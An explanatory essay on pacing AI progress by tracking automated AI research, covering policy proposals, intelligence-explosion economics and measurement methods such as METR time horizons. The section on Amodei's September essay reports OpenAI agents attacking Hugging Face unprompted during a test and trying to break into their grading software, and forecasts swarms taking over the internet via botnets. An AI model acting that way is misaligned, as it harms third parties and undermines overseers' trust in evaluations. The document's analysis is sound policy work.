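# Automated AI research as the measure for pacing AI progress

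## What does it mean to pace AI by its ability to do AI research?

Pacing AI means deliberately choosing how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily halting them. Academics and critics of the industry had called for a slowdown for years, and in 2026 the people who build the most advanced systems, known as frontier AI, began asking for the means to slow down too. AI improves at different speeds in different fields, so anyone who wants to pace it must first decide which kind of progress to track. One proposal is to track the share of AI research that AI systems now do.

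AI research here means the research and engineering that improve AI systems: the experiments, the training, and the code for both. Automated AI research is the part that AI systems do, from helping with a single task to carrying out whole projects without people. Help with single tasks is already routine. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the major AI company Anthropic, observed in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at such companies, when four years earlier they could barely write one coherent line.

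Automated AI research may lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. People use the term for both weak and strong versions of this loop. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), thinks a weak version already exists, since AI does part of the work of the engineers who build it. He thinks closing the loop, so that AI handles everything from generating training data to designing and evaluating the next model, would be a change in kind, not just degree.

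This affects the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Hammond expects a closed loop to produce an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least once every 24 hours. Improvements of that size used to take three to six months. This forecast is at the fast end, but even a much smaller speed-up would leave safety researchers and legislators with less time per model than they have now.

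Writers on pacing agree on the general idea but differ on what they would control. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, treats pacing as controlling the rate of progress, which would be faster while security and institutions are coping and slower when they are not. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, define it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive in a given jurisdiction. Leicht's approach would not rule out any capability level, while the AI Futures approach could leave progress unrestricted until models neared the given level. Both fall under what Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls capability restraint, the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it.

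A pause is a stronger measure than pacing. Daniel Eth, a writer on AI safety whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto the car, at least until someone can turn the engine off. Dean W. Ball, who signed the July statement described below, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. So someone can support pacing without thinking that AI is moving too fast now.

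### Variable, threshold and lever

A driver who sees that the car is over the speed limit presses the brake. In AI policy, the equivalent of the car's speed is the pacing variable, the quantity someone watches to decide whether progress is too fast. The equivalent of the speed limit is the threshold, the level or rate that triggers a stated response. The equivalent of the brake is the lever, the thing someone restricts to change the speed of progress.

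Pressing a car's brake reliably lowers the speedometer reading, but in AI the lever and the variable it is meant to control are less tightly coupled. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as one of several options, that a government measure frontier models with a capability index, a single score that combines results on many benchmarks, and use the readings to adjust how companies divide their computing power between research and other work. In this proposal, the index is the variable and the division of computing power is the lever. How much changing the division would change the index is an empirical question.

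Amodei's June proposal would require outside testing for any model above a certain amount of computing power, and would let the government block a model's deployment if the results were bad enough, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). Blocking deployment controls what reaches the public, but it does not by itself stop a company from using the model in its own laboratories, where automated AI research takes place.

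A threshold can also exist without requiring a slowdown. Anthropic's safety policy contains one for automated research. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause. What the company must do once the threshold is met is a separate decision.

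Keeping the terms apart matters because "pace automated AI research" can mean two things. One is watching automated research and slowing AI in response, by whatever lever works. The other is restricting automated research itself, for instance by keeping new models out of it for a time, because another measure, such as hacking ability, has risen too quickly. A person could reasonably support either without the other.

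### Which progress counts?

The choice of variable matters because AI improves unevenly, so different measures can show different rates of progress. Hammond says AI has reached "spikey forms of superintelligence" in mathematics and cybersecurity, and he attributes this to training in fields with verifiable answers. A program can check a proof or detect whether an attack on a piece of software worked, so a model can practise on enormous numbers of problems without waiting for a human judge. Models have much less to practise on in fields where success is slow or hard to judge.

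"Slow down to a manageable rate" has no single meaning until someone says which progress counts. Suppose that over one year a model becomes four times as good at finding software flaws, twice as good at proving theorems, and barely better at planning laboratory work. A bank's security team and a biosafety officer would disagree about whether that rate was manageable, and both could be right about their own field. Leicht, writing in November 2026, thought that nobody yet knew what pacing meant in practice, and that this vagueness was muddling the politics, with opponents attacking supporters for things the supporters do not want and supporters promising benefits that might never come.

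The main candidates for the variable are these:

- A general capability index. Lifland and colleagues mention the Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. An index is broad, but an average can hide a spike in one dangerous field, and companies can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues would therefore like some of the tests to stay private.
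- Training compute, the computing power that goes into making a model. Auditors can count it before anyone knows what the model can do. It measures an input, though, and better methods draw more ability from the same input.
- Ability in each dangerous field, such as hacking or the design of pathogens. This comes closest to the harms themselves. It also yields several readings and no single speed, so somebody still has to decide which of them governs.
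- Automated AI research, which one could gauge by the share of the work that AI does or by how much faster research goes with its help.

The case for pacing AI by its ability to do AI research is that such research leads to improvements in AI's other abilities, so a speed-up in research should be visible before its effects reach them. The main objection is that some dangers, especially in cybersecurity and biology, can become serious while AI research is still progressing at its usual speed.

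### How automated research came to the fore in 2026

In June, Amodei proposed mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Seven weeks later, automated research had become the centre of the discussion.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and eventually 1,386. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

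Their only request is that Washington back work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The wording leaves open whether automated development is the thing to watch or the thing to restrict.

The signatories' reasoning starts from the leading developers' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much that would accelerate progress, but capabilities might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may then want more time for security measures and oversight. No company or country will readily slow down alone, because its rivals would pull ahead, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*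 (2026) is named after the standard model of this situation, in which each party does better by continuing whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all held back. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording of the signatories' statement.

Some signatories added personal comments, which show that they had different capabilities in mind. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of the point at which AI's ability to create better AI becomes self-sustaining, "just like a runaway nuclear chain reaction". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary as automated research speeds up progress. But Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind wanted tools to pace "the riskiest capabilities", and Dawn Song of Meta began with evidence that AI agents can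 find and exploit flaws in real software. Gao's comment supports measuring AI's ability to do AI research, while Song's evidence would justify measuring its ability to hack.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the statement, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to break into the software that graded their performance.

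The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could have caused a catastrophe, and that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The speed-up in research is a direct reason to watch automated research. The attack on Hugging Face does not appear to be, because it was a failure of control in a hacking test and would have been alarming at any pace of research. Amodei's forecast connects the two, because the faster capabilities grow, the less time there is between a harmless failure and a ruinous one.

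Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, because coordination among competitors raises legal problems.
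3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with due attention to how anyone would verify compliance. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, gives a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as a possible starting point.

Altman agreed the same day that the frontier needed pacing and promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI, in a reply that *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces. The limits in the second step would have to specify a pacing variable, and "unchecked AI progress" is not yet something we can measure. Amodei came closer to naming a variable in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among the principles for a future law, with pacing the frontier as a separate item.

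In the September essay, Amodei also addresses the old question of what anyone would do with the extra time from a slowdown. He thinks the question had no good answer in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment (whether an AI system does what its makers intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the behaviour that worries people, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks that if researchers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

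Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, lists the four kinds of work that Amodei would do with the extra two years: better day-to-day operations, such as monitoring and isolating models; alignment; interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model; and testing, which gets harder as models get better at appearing aligned. Ball objects that all four produce knowledge that stays inside the company. This objection fits much of the daily work, but it seems too strong overall, since Anthropic's outside evaluators may publish their findings without its editorial control.

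A more basic dispute is over how much time is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the United States' lead over China, starting with a pause as soon as possible. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver has to stop, not just slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. The time needed also affects the choice of threshold. A limit that takes effect once AI is already doing much of the research might still leave enough time for a year or two of work, but if the work needs many years, the limit would have to take effect well before that point.

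## Why would AI research set the speed of progress in other fields?

A threshold on automated research is worth having only if faster AI research makes AI advance faster in other fields too. The idea that it would dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, it could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

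Good's machine already outdid people at everything, so Good never had to ask whether skill at research would spread to other kinds of work. Current models are far better at some tasks than at others, and improving them takes huge amounts of hardware as well as thought. The present-day argument therefore has more steps in it:

1. AI systems do more of AI research.
2. Research output rises.
3. Models improve faster.
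4. The gains reach fields other than AI research.
5. The world outside the laboratories feels them.

Any of these can be true even if the next one is false. Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems are doing more of the research. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and engineering work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The figure appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

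However, AI's share of the work does not show how much it contributes to progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They start from researchers' common remark that agents contribute to frontier research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. A robot that clears the lower branches may pick most of the apples in the orchard and still leave people to climb for the rest as slowly as before.

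### How much research does more labour buy?

AI research needs labour, to think of ideas and write the code that tests them. It also needs research compute, the computing power that runs the tests. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a simple formula for combining the two, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

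research output = labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of its starting level. Labour of 4 means everyone at the company does everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Having four times as many employees would help much less, because people duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results.

To double its research output without more research compute, a company needs about 3.5 times as much labour, because labour^0.55 must equal 2 and 2^(1/0.55) is about 3.5. If it also doubles its research compute, it needs only twice the labour, because 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs always doubles the output, and doubling only one always increases it by less.

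Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement and thinks that 0.7 and 0.3, either way round, are also somewhat plausible. He also thinks that only about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms, with the rest coming from larger training runs, which faster researchers do nothing to enlarge. To find the effect on AI progress as a whole, he therefore multiplies research output by two thirds and adds one third. The choice of exponent matters a good deal:

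| Exponent on labour | Labour needed to double research output | Speed of overall AI progress with 4 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 1.3 times |

With Greenblatt's preferred exponents, doubling the speed of overall progress takes about 5.3 times the labour. Gains shrink further when AI helps with only part of the labour. In *My picture of the present in AI*, also from April 2026, Greenblatt guessed that AI was making engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

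These numbers are modest compared with those usually associated with an intelligence explosion, and the difference comes from full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a company could run if models reached expert level at today's running costs. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

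Greenblatt's formula does not give a reliable estimate of what 20 million researchers would achieve. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, and 20 million copies would add staff rather than make staff faster. Still, the estimate shows why automation could achieve things that hiring cannot.

The formula also makes it harder to say what caused a given speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, observes that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy them more research compute. If Anthropic did so in proportion to its researchers' speed-up, AI's share of the company's recent acceleration falls below half. Someone who measured only research output would credit AI with gains that came from the extra compute.

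### When does faster research feed on itself?

A single increase in labour speeds up research only temporarily. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Cotra points out that AI companies used to keep up with this rising difficulty by hiring people and adding hardware at a steady rate. Once progress speeds up, they also use up the easy ideas faster, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

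Whether it grows fast enough depends on a quantity economists call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency here means how much a model can do with a given amount of computing power, and cumulative research effort means all the research done so far.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that the hardware stays fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes exactly twice as much work, it takes the same time as the last. If it takes less than twice the work, the larger workforce finishes sooner. If it takes more, progress slows even though the workforce has doubled. With a first doubling that took 12 months, the sequence goes as follows:

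| r | Work for the next doubling, compared with the last | Size of the AI workforce, compared with the last | Length of successive doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 12, 24, 48 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 12, 12, 12 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 12, 8.5, 6 months |

So r above 1 means acceleration on fixed hardware, and r below 1 means that progress fades.

Chan and colleagues derive the same condition from a standard equation in the economics of innovation, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ. A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour at a given moment. The exponent λ describes how much a larger workforce adds at once, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises as software improves only if λ exceeds β, and r is λ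 divided by β. The table above uses λ = 1.

The best-known case that r could be high enough is *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, two researchers connected with the research organisation Forethought. They argued from data on how fast research effort had improved AI algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even with no additional chips. Both also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which relies on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill's central values for r lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, but the 90% intervals are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals extend below 1, so the data in those subfields are compatible with progress that fades.

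Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Software improvements now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today after about 17 months of full automation.

The value of λ looks generous, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers would immediately more than double what they achieve. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which would still be extremely fast.

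A larger doubt is whether the estimates of r are too high. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers and computing power increased together over the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware. If research compute grew exactly in step with the number of researchers, Greenblatt's formula implies that labour alone would account for roughly 0.55 of the measured return. The range for r would then fall from 1.2 to 1.9 down to about 0.7 to 1.0, which is break-even at best.

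The estimates may also be too low. Most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better use of tools. They also count researchers without regard to quality, and a more capable model might have ideas that no number of weaker ones would reach. Whatever its value now, r must eventually fall below 1, because there is a limit to what hardware can do. The equation leaves out this limit, and when r is above 1 it gives infinite progress in finite time, which is a good reason not to trust its long-range predictions.

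So far, this section has described a laboratory in which AI does everything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for the partly automated laboratories of 2026, under which acceleration could sustain itself without more people or hardware. The product of three numbers has to exceed 1: the return on research effort, the gain in capability from better algorithms, and the gain in research effort from better capability.

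They set the return on research effort at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each been tripling every year. They estimate from published data that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, so each point must make research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, based on what AI engineers report. On these numbers the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger.

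The verdict is sensitive to the estimate of how fast software efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year, rather than threefold. If that is right and the inputs still only tripled, the required gain drops to about 7%, and the loop already passes the test.

### Can AI research outrun its hardware?

Most of the difficulty with this argument comes from its assumption that hardware stays fixed. An idea for a better algorithm is of little use until someone has tested it, and tests use chips. Tom Davidson, who with Eth made the case for an explosion, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) that limited computing power was the strongest objection to their case. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, said in the same article that automating the research effort would be useful but would not by itself "drive this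 enormous capabilities progress".

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how far research labour can replace experiments. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of research compute. When it is below 1, limited compute caps research output however many researchers there are. Greenblatt's formula is the borderline case, σ = 1, in which output has no ceiling but each extra unit of labour adds less.

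*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over those years. If a company responds by shifting heavily towards computing power, then computing power is a good substitute for researchers. The paper found a σ of 2.58, which would leave room for an intelligence explosion.

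They then counted how many experiments a company could afford at close to the size of its best models, because a test on a small model may reveal little about a large one. As those models have grown, the cost of each such experiment has risen faster than salaries. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would produce no extra progress.

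Neither estimate is very reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, since it assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate is sensitive to how computing power is priced, and a different pricing method lowers it to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1.

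Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could progressively speed up both. This works for experiments of a fixed size, but Whitfill and Wu observe that the company also applies the same improvements to its largest models. If an informative experiment must always be about as large as the best model, it still takes the same share of the company's chips.

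The way around this limit is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers can predict how a large model will behave from a test a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one at full size. A fixed advantage of this kind makes research faster but doesn't change whether it accelerates. For that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at such predictions. They might, but there is little evidence either way, and Chan and colleagues call it mixed.

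Software progress may depend on hardware even more closely than this. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of software tasks that AI can complete as a result of growth in computing power. Under OpenAI's projections for its hardware, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than if task length kept doubling every seven months, which was the trend at the time. Chan and colleagues estimate that the doubling time has been about three months since 2024, which suggests that something besides hardware has been helping.

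Tasks that AI cannot do could also slow progress. Suppose a company's training process has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces that step's computing power to zero, the total only halves, and then progress stops until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect such spurts because AI will probably help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and least with designing new architectures.

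*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects that a single measure of software quality combines. Better efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while better capability reduces the number of tasks that only people can do. The paper treats research tasks as complements, meaning that more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. On that view, a company could double its AI workforce many times and gain little if the research still had to wait for a few people's judgement.

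Some delays don't depend on labour. Large training runs can last three months or more, and a faster researcher still has to wait for the result. Companies can avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model with further training, though how far that can go is unclear.

### Do the gains reach other fields?

Even a fast, self-sustaining loop might mainly make AI better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. In their equations, the loop needs only narrow capabilities. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving them fast enough, and that rate of improvement could fall if, for example, there were too little data on the work involved.

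Most of the evidence so far comes from narrow tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of that evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. AI research has many clear measures of success, while running a hospital ward has few and persuading a hostile committee has none.

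The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that the need for real-world data will slow AI down a great deal, according to Transformer. Even a model that reasons perfectly can fail if it lacks crucial facts about the world, and it cannot deduce all of them. Erdil finds this persuasive. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, a debate about recursive self-improvement, the host Dwarkesh Patel describes a similar doubt, that human expert data seems to underlie most of today's progress and a faster research loop does not obviously produce more of it.

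Davidson's answer is that AI companies build the models and also produce the most relevant data, which are records of people doing AI research. This is a good defence of the loop, but it gives little support to the claim that other fields will keep up, since a biology laboratory or a shipping firm is not inside an AI company. If anything, it suggests that a narrow acceleration is more likely, because AI research could speed ahead while other fields wait for data.

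AI research includes finding ways for models to learn from less real-world data. Automated researchers could build realistic practice environments for other professions, generate artificial training data and find methods that need fewer examples. Chan and colleagues count synthetic data and training environments among the software advances that could drive an explosion in AI progress. But they also say that progress in fields such as biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world.

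In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) rejects the usual inference and argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence across all domains. This claim goes further than the evidence so far, which shows that gains are fastest where answers are easy to check, but not that gains elsewhere are absent or will stay small.

The effect would differ from field to field. Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, names three things that determine its size: the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose laboratory work and clinical trials take up 80% of the time in a drug project. An AI that did all the rest instantly would shorten the project by a fifth. It would shorten a software project by a much larger fraction if the work consisted almost entirely of reading and writing code.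 A better model might also choose drugs that fail less often, and that could be worth more than the time saved.

### Would the rest of the world feel it?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised a different objection in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They argued that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and comparatively little from automating research and development. They expect rapid growth to come from broad automation and the investment that goes with it, including investment in chip factories.

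AI's economic value does not determine which kind of progress comes first. Even if most of that value lies in automating offices and warehouses, AI research still sets the pace if automated AI research produces the models that can do that work.

However, the essay raises a real difficulty about the direction of cause and effect, because AI research needs chips and someone has to pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues include this in their fullest model, in which more capable AI produces more economic output, which pays for more computing power and data, which make AI more capable. If that route matters most, AI research has to wait for the rest of the economy to grow. For now the wait is short, because investors supply most of the money that AI companies spend, in expectation of future automation. Investors' willingness to keep funding AI before that automation arrives still limits AI research,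 though perhaps less than Erdil and Barnett's argument requires.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical about the last step in the chain, in which the gains reach the wider world. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing a method from building products and from adoption, which is limited by how fast people and institutions change. For example, factories took decades to get much out of electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

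Adoption has been slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

Patel disagrees in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Firms hire people all the time, even though it is hard to tell who is good and mistakes are costly. Copying a model already known to work well avoids that risk, so firms should adopt capable AI labour faster than they hire people. Patel thinks that if models matched human workers, firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. In his view, AI companies were earning about a ten-thousandth of what knowledge workers earn because their models were still nowhere near as capable.

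Patel's reply is convincing for an AI that can do a whole job, but much less so for one that can do half of it and needs the office reorganised around it. The reply therefore depends on the gains reaching broad, messy work, which is the least certain part of the argument. Slow adoption also delays AI's effects much more in some places than in others. An AI company can use a new model in its own research almost at once, without waiting for customers, so the loop of AI improving AI research can run well ahead of any effects an executive would notice.

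### How far upstream is AI research?

There is good evidence that AI is doing more of AI research and that this raises research output, although estimates of how much vary widely. There is also fair evidence that models improve faster as a result, at least on work that a program can check. It is unclear whether the loop can sustain itself on fixed hardware, because plausible values of r and σ fall on both sides of the threshold. The evidence is weakest for transfer to work that is hard to check, and ordinary firms have so far been slow to adopt AI.

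Calling AI research "upstream of everything" is therefore too strong. AI research improves what a model can do with given chips and data, but it depends on the supply of chips and on the revenue and investment that pay for them. Progress in medicine or manufacturing also depends on experiments, trials, construction and permits, which take time of their own.

Automated AI research is still worth tracking because a jump in research output can be an early sign that models are about to improve quickly, especially in fields that resemble AI research. Steady output is less informative, since larger training runs or specialised training can improve a particular ability without a rise in research output.

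## How much is AI speeding up AI research, and how is that measured?

Published estimates of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic in 2026 run from less than twofold to about twelvefold. Some of that spread is disagreement, but much of it comes from measuring different things. An engineer might write code eight times as fast with AI but get through only three times as much research, because reading, arguing and deciding what to try take nearly as long as before. The company's research as a whole might then go less than twice as fast, because experiments still wait for chips. People call each of these speedups "uplift", meaning how many times faster someone works, or research advances, with AI than without it.

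No method measures research output directly. Evaluators test models on research tasks, ask staff how much AI helps them, measure how much code is written, look at what companies spend money on, or track how quickly finished models improve. Tests give the earliest warning, since a model can pass one before anybody uses it for research. How quickly finished models improve is closest to what a pacing policy would try to control, but it shows up last.

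### Tests on research tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an engineer five hours, however long the model itself takes.

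The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons are nearly too short for the latest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66) for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The test had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, and for many of the long ones METR had guessed how long a human would take instead of measuring it. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the twelve-hour figure literally, but still concluded that a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year had been much too low.

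Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. If three experts each attempt 30 tasks that last a month, the timings alone take seven and a half years of expert work, and newer models may have come out by the time they finish.

In November 2026 METR extended its time horizon test with tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at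 scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing an evaluation is much closer to a senior researcher's job than fixing a bug is, so the failure is some evidence that people still supply the judgement. It is poor evidence about speed, though, because a test that every model fails, or that every model passes, cannot show how fast models are improving. Open-ended work also needs human graders, so scoring is slow and open to dispute. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and said that much more work was needed.

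Even where the time horizon works well, equal steps on it may not be equally hard. METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 counts the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere, so the first of those tenfold jumps is much easier than the second. METR's chart therefore makes progress look faster than it was in the years when models crossed that 2-to-30-minute range. If the time horizon has kept doubling at the same pace since then, the underlying ability has probably been improving faster than before.

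METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its results, covers public models, sometimes well after their release, and skips some releases. But the models that matter most for automated research are the ones a company uses internally before anyone outside can test them.

### Trials, surveys and lines of code

A task test measures what a model can do alone. The cleanest way to measure how much it helps people at work is a randomised trial, where developers are randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. METR ran one in early 2025 with open-source developers. AI made the developers about 20% slower, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

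Models have become much better since then, but the trials have become harder to run. In a later study, between 30% and 50% of developers told METR (2026) that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI helps most on those tasks, so METR regarded the study's estimate of the speed-up as probably a lower bound. The most active AI users may not take part. Trials need people to work without AI for comparison, and fewer will agree to do so as AI becomes more useful.

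Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give anything up, but they depend on people's impressions, which in 2025 were wrong even about the direction of the effect. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing of the questions was a problem. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

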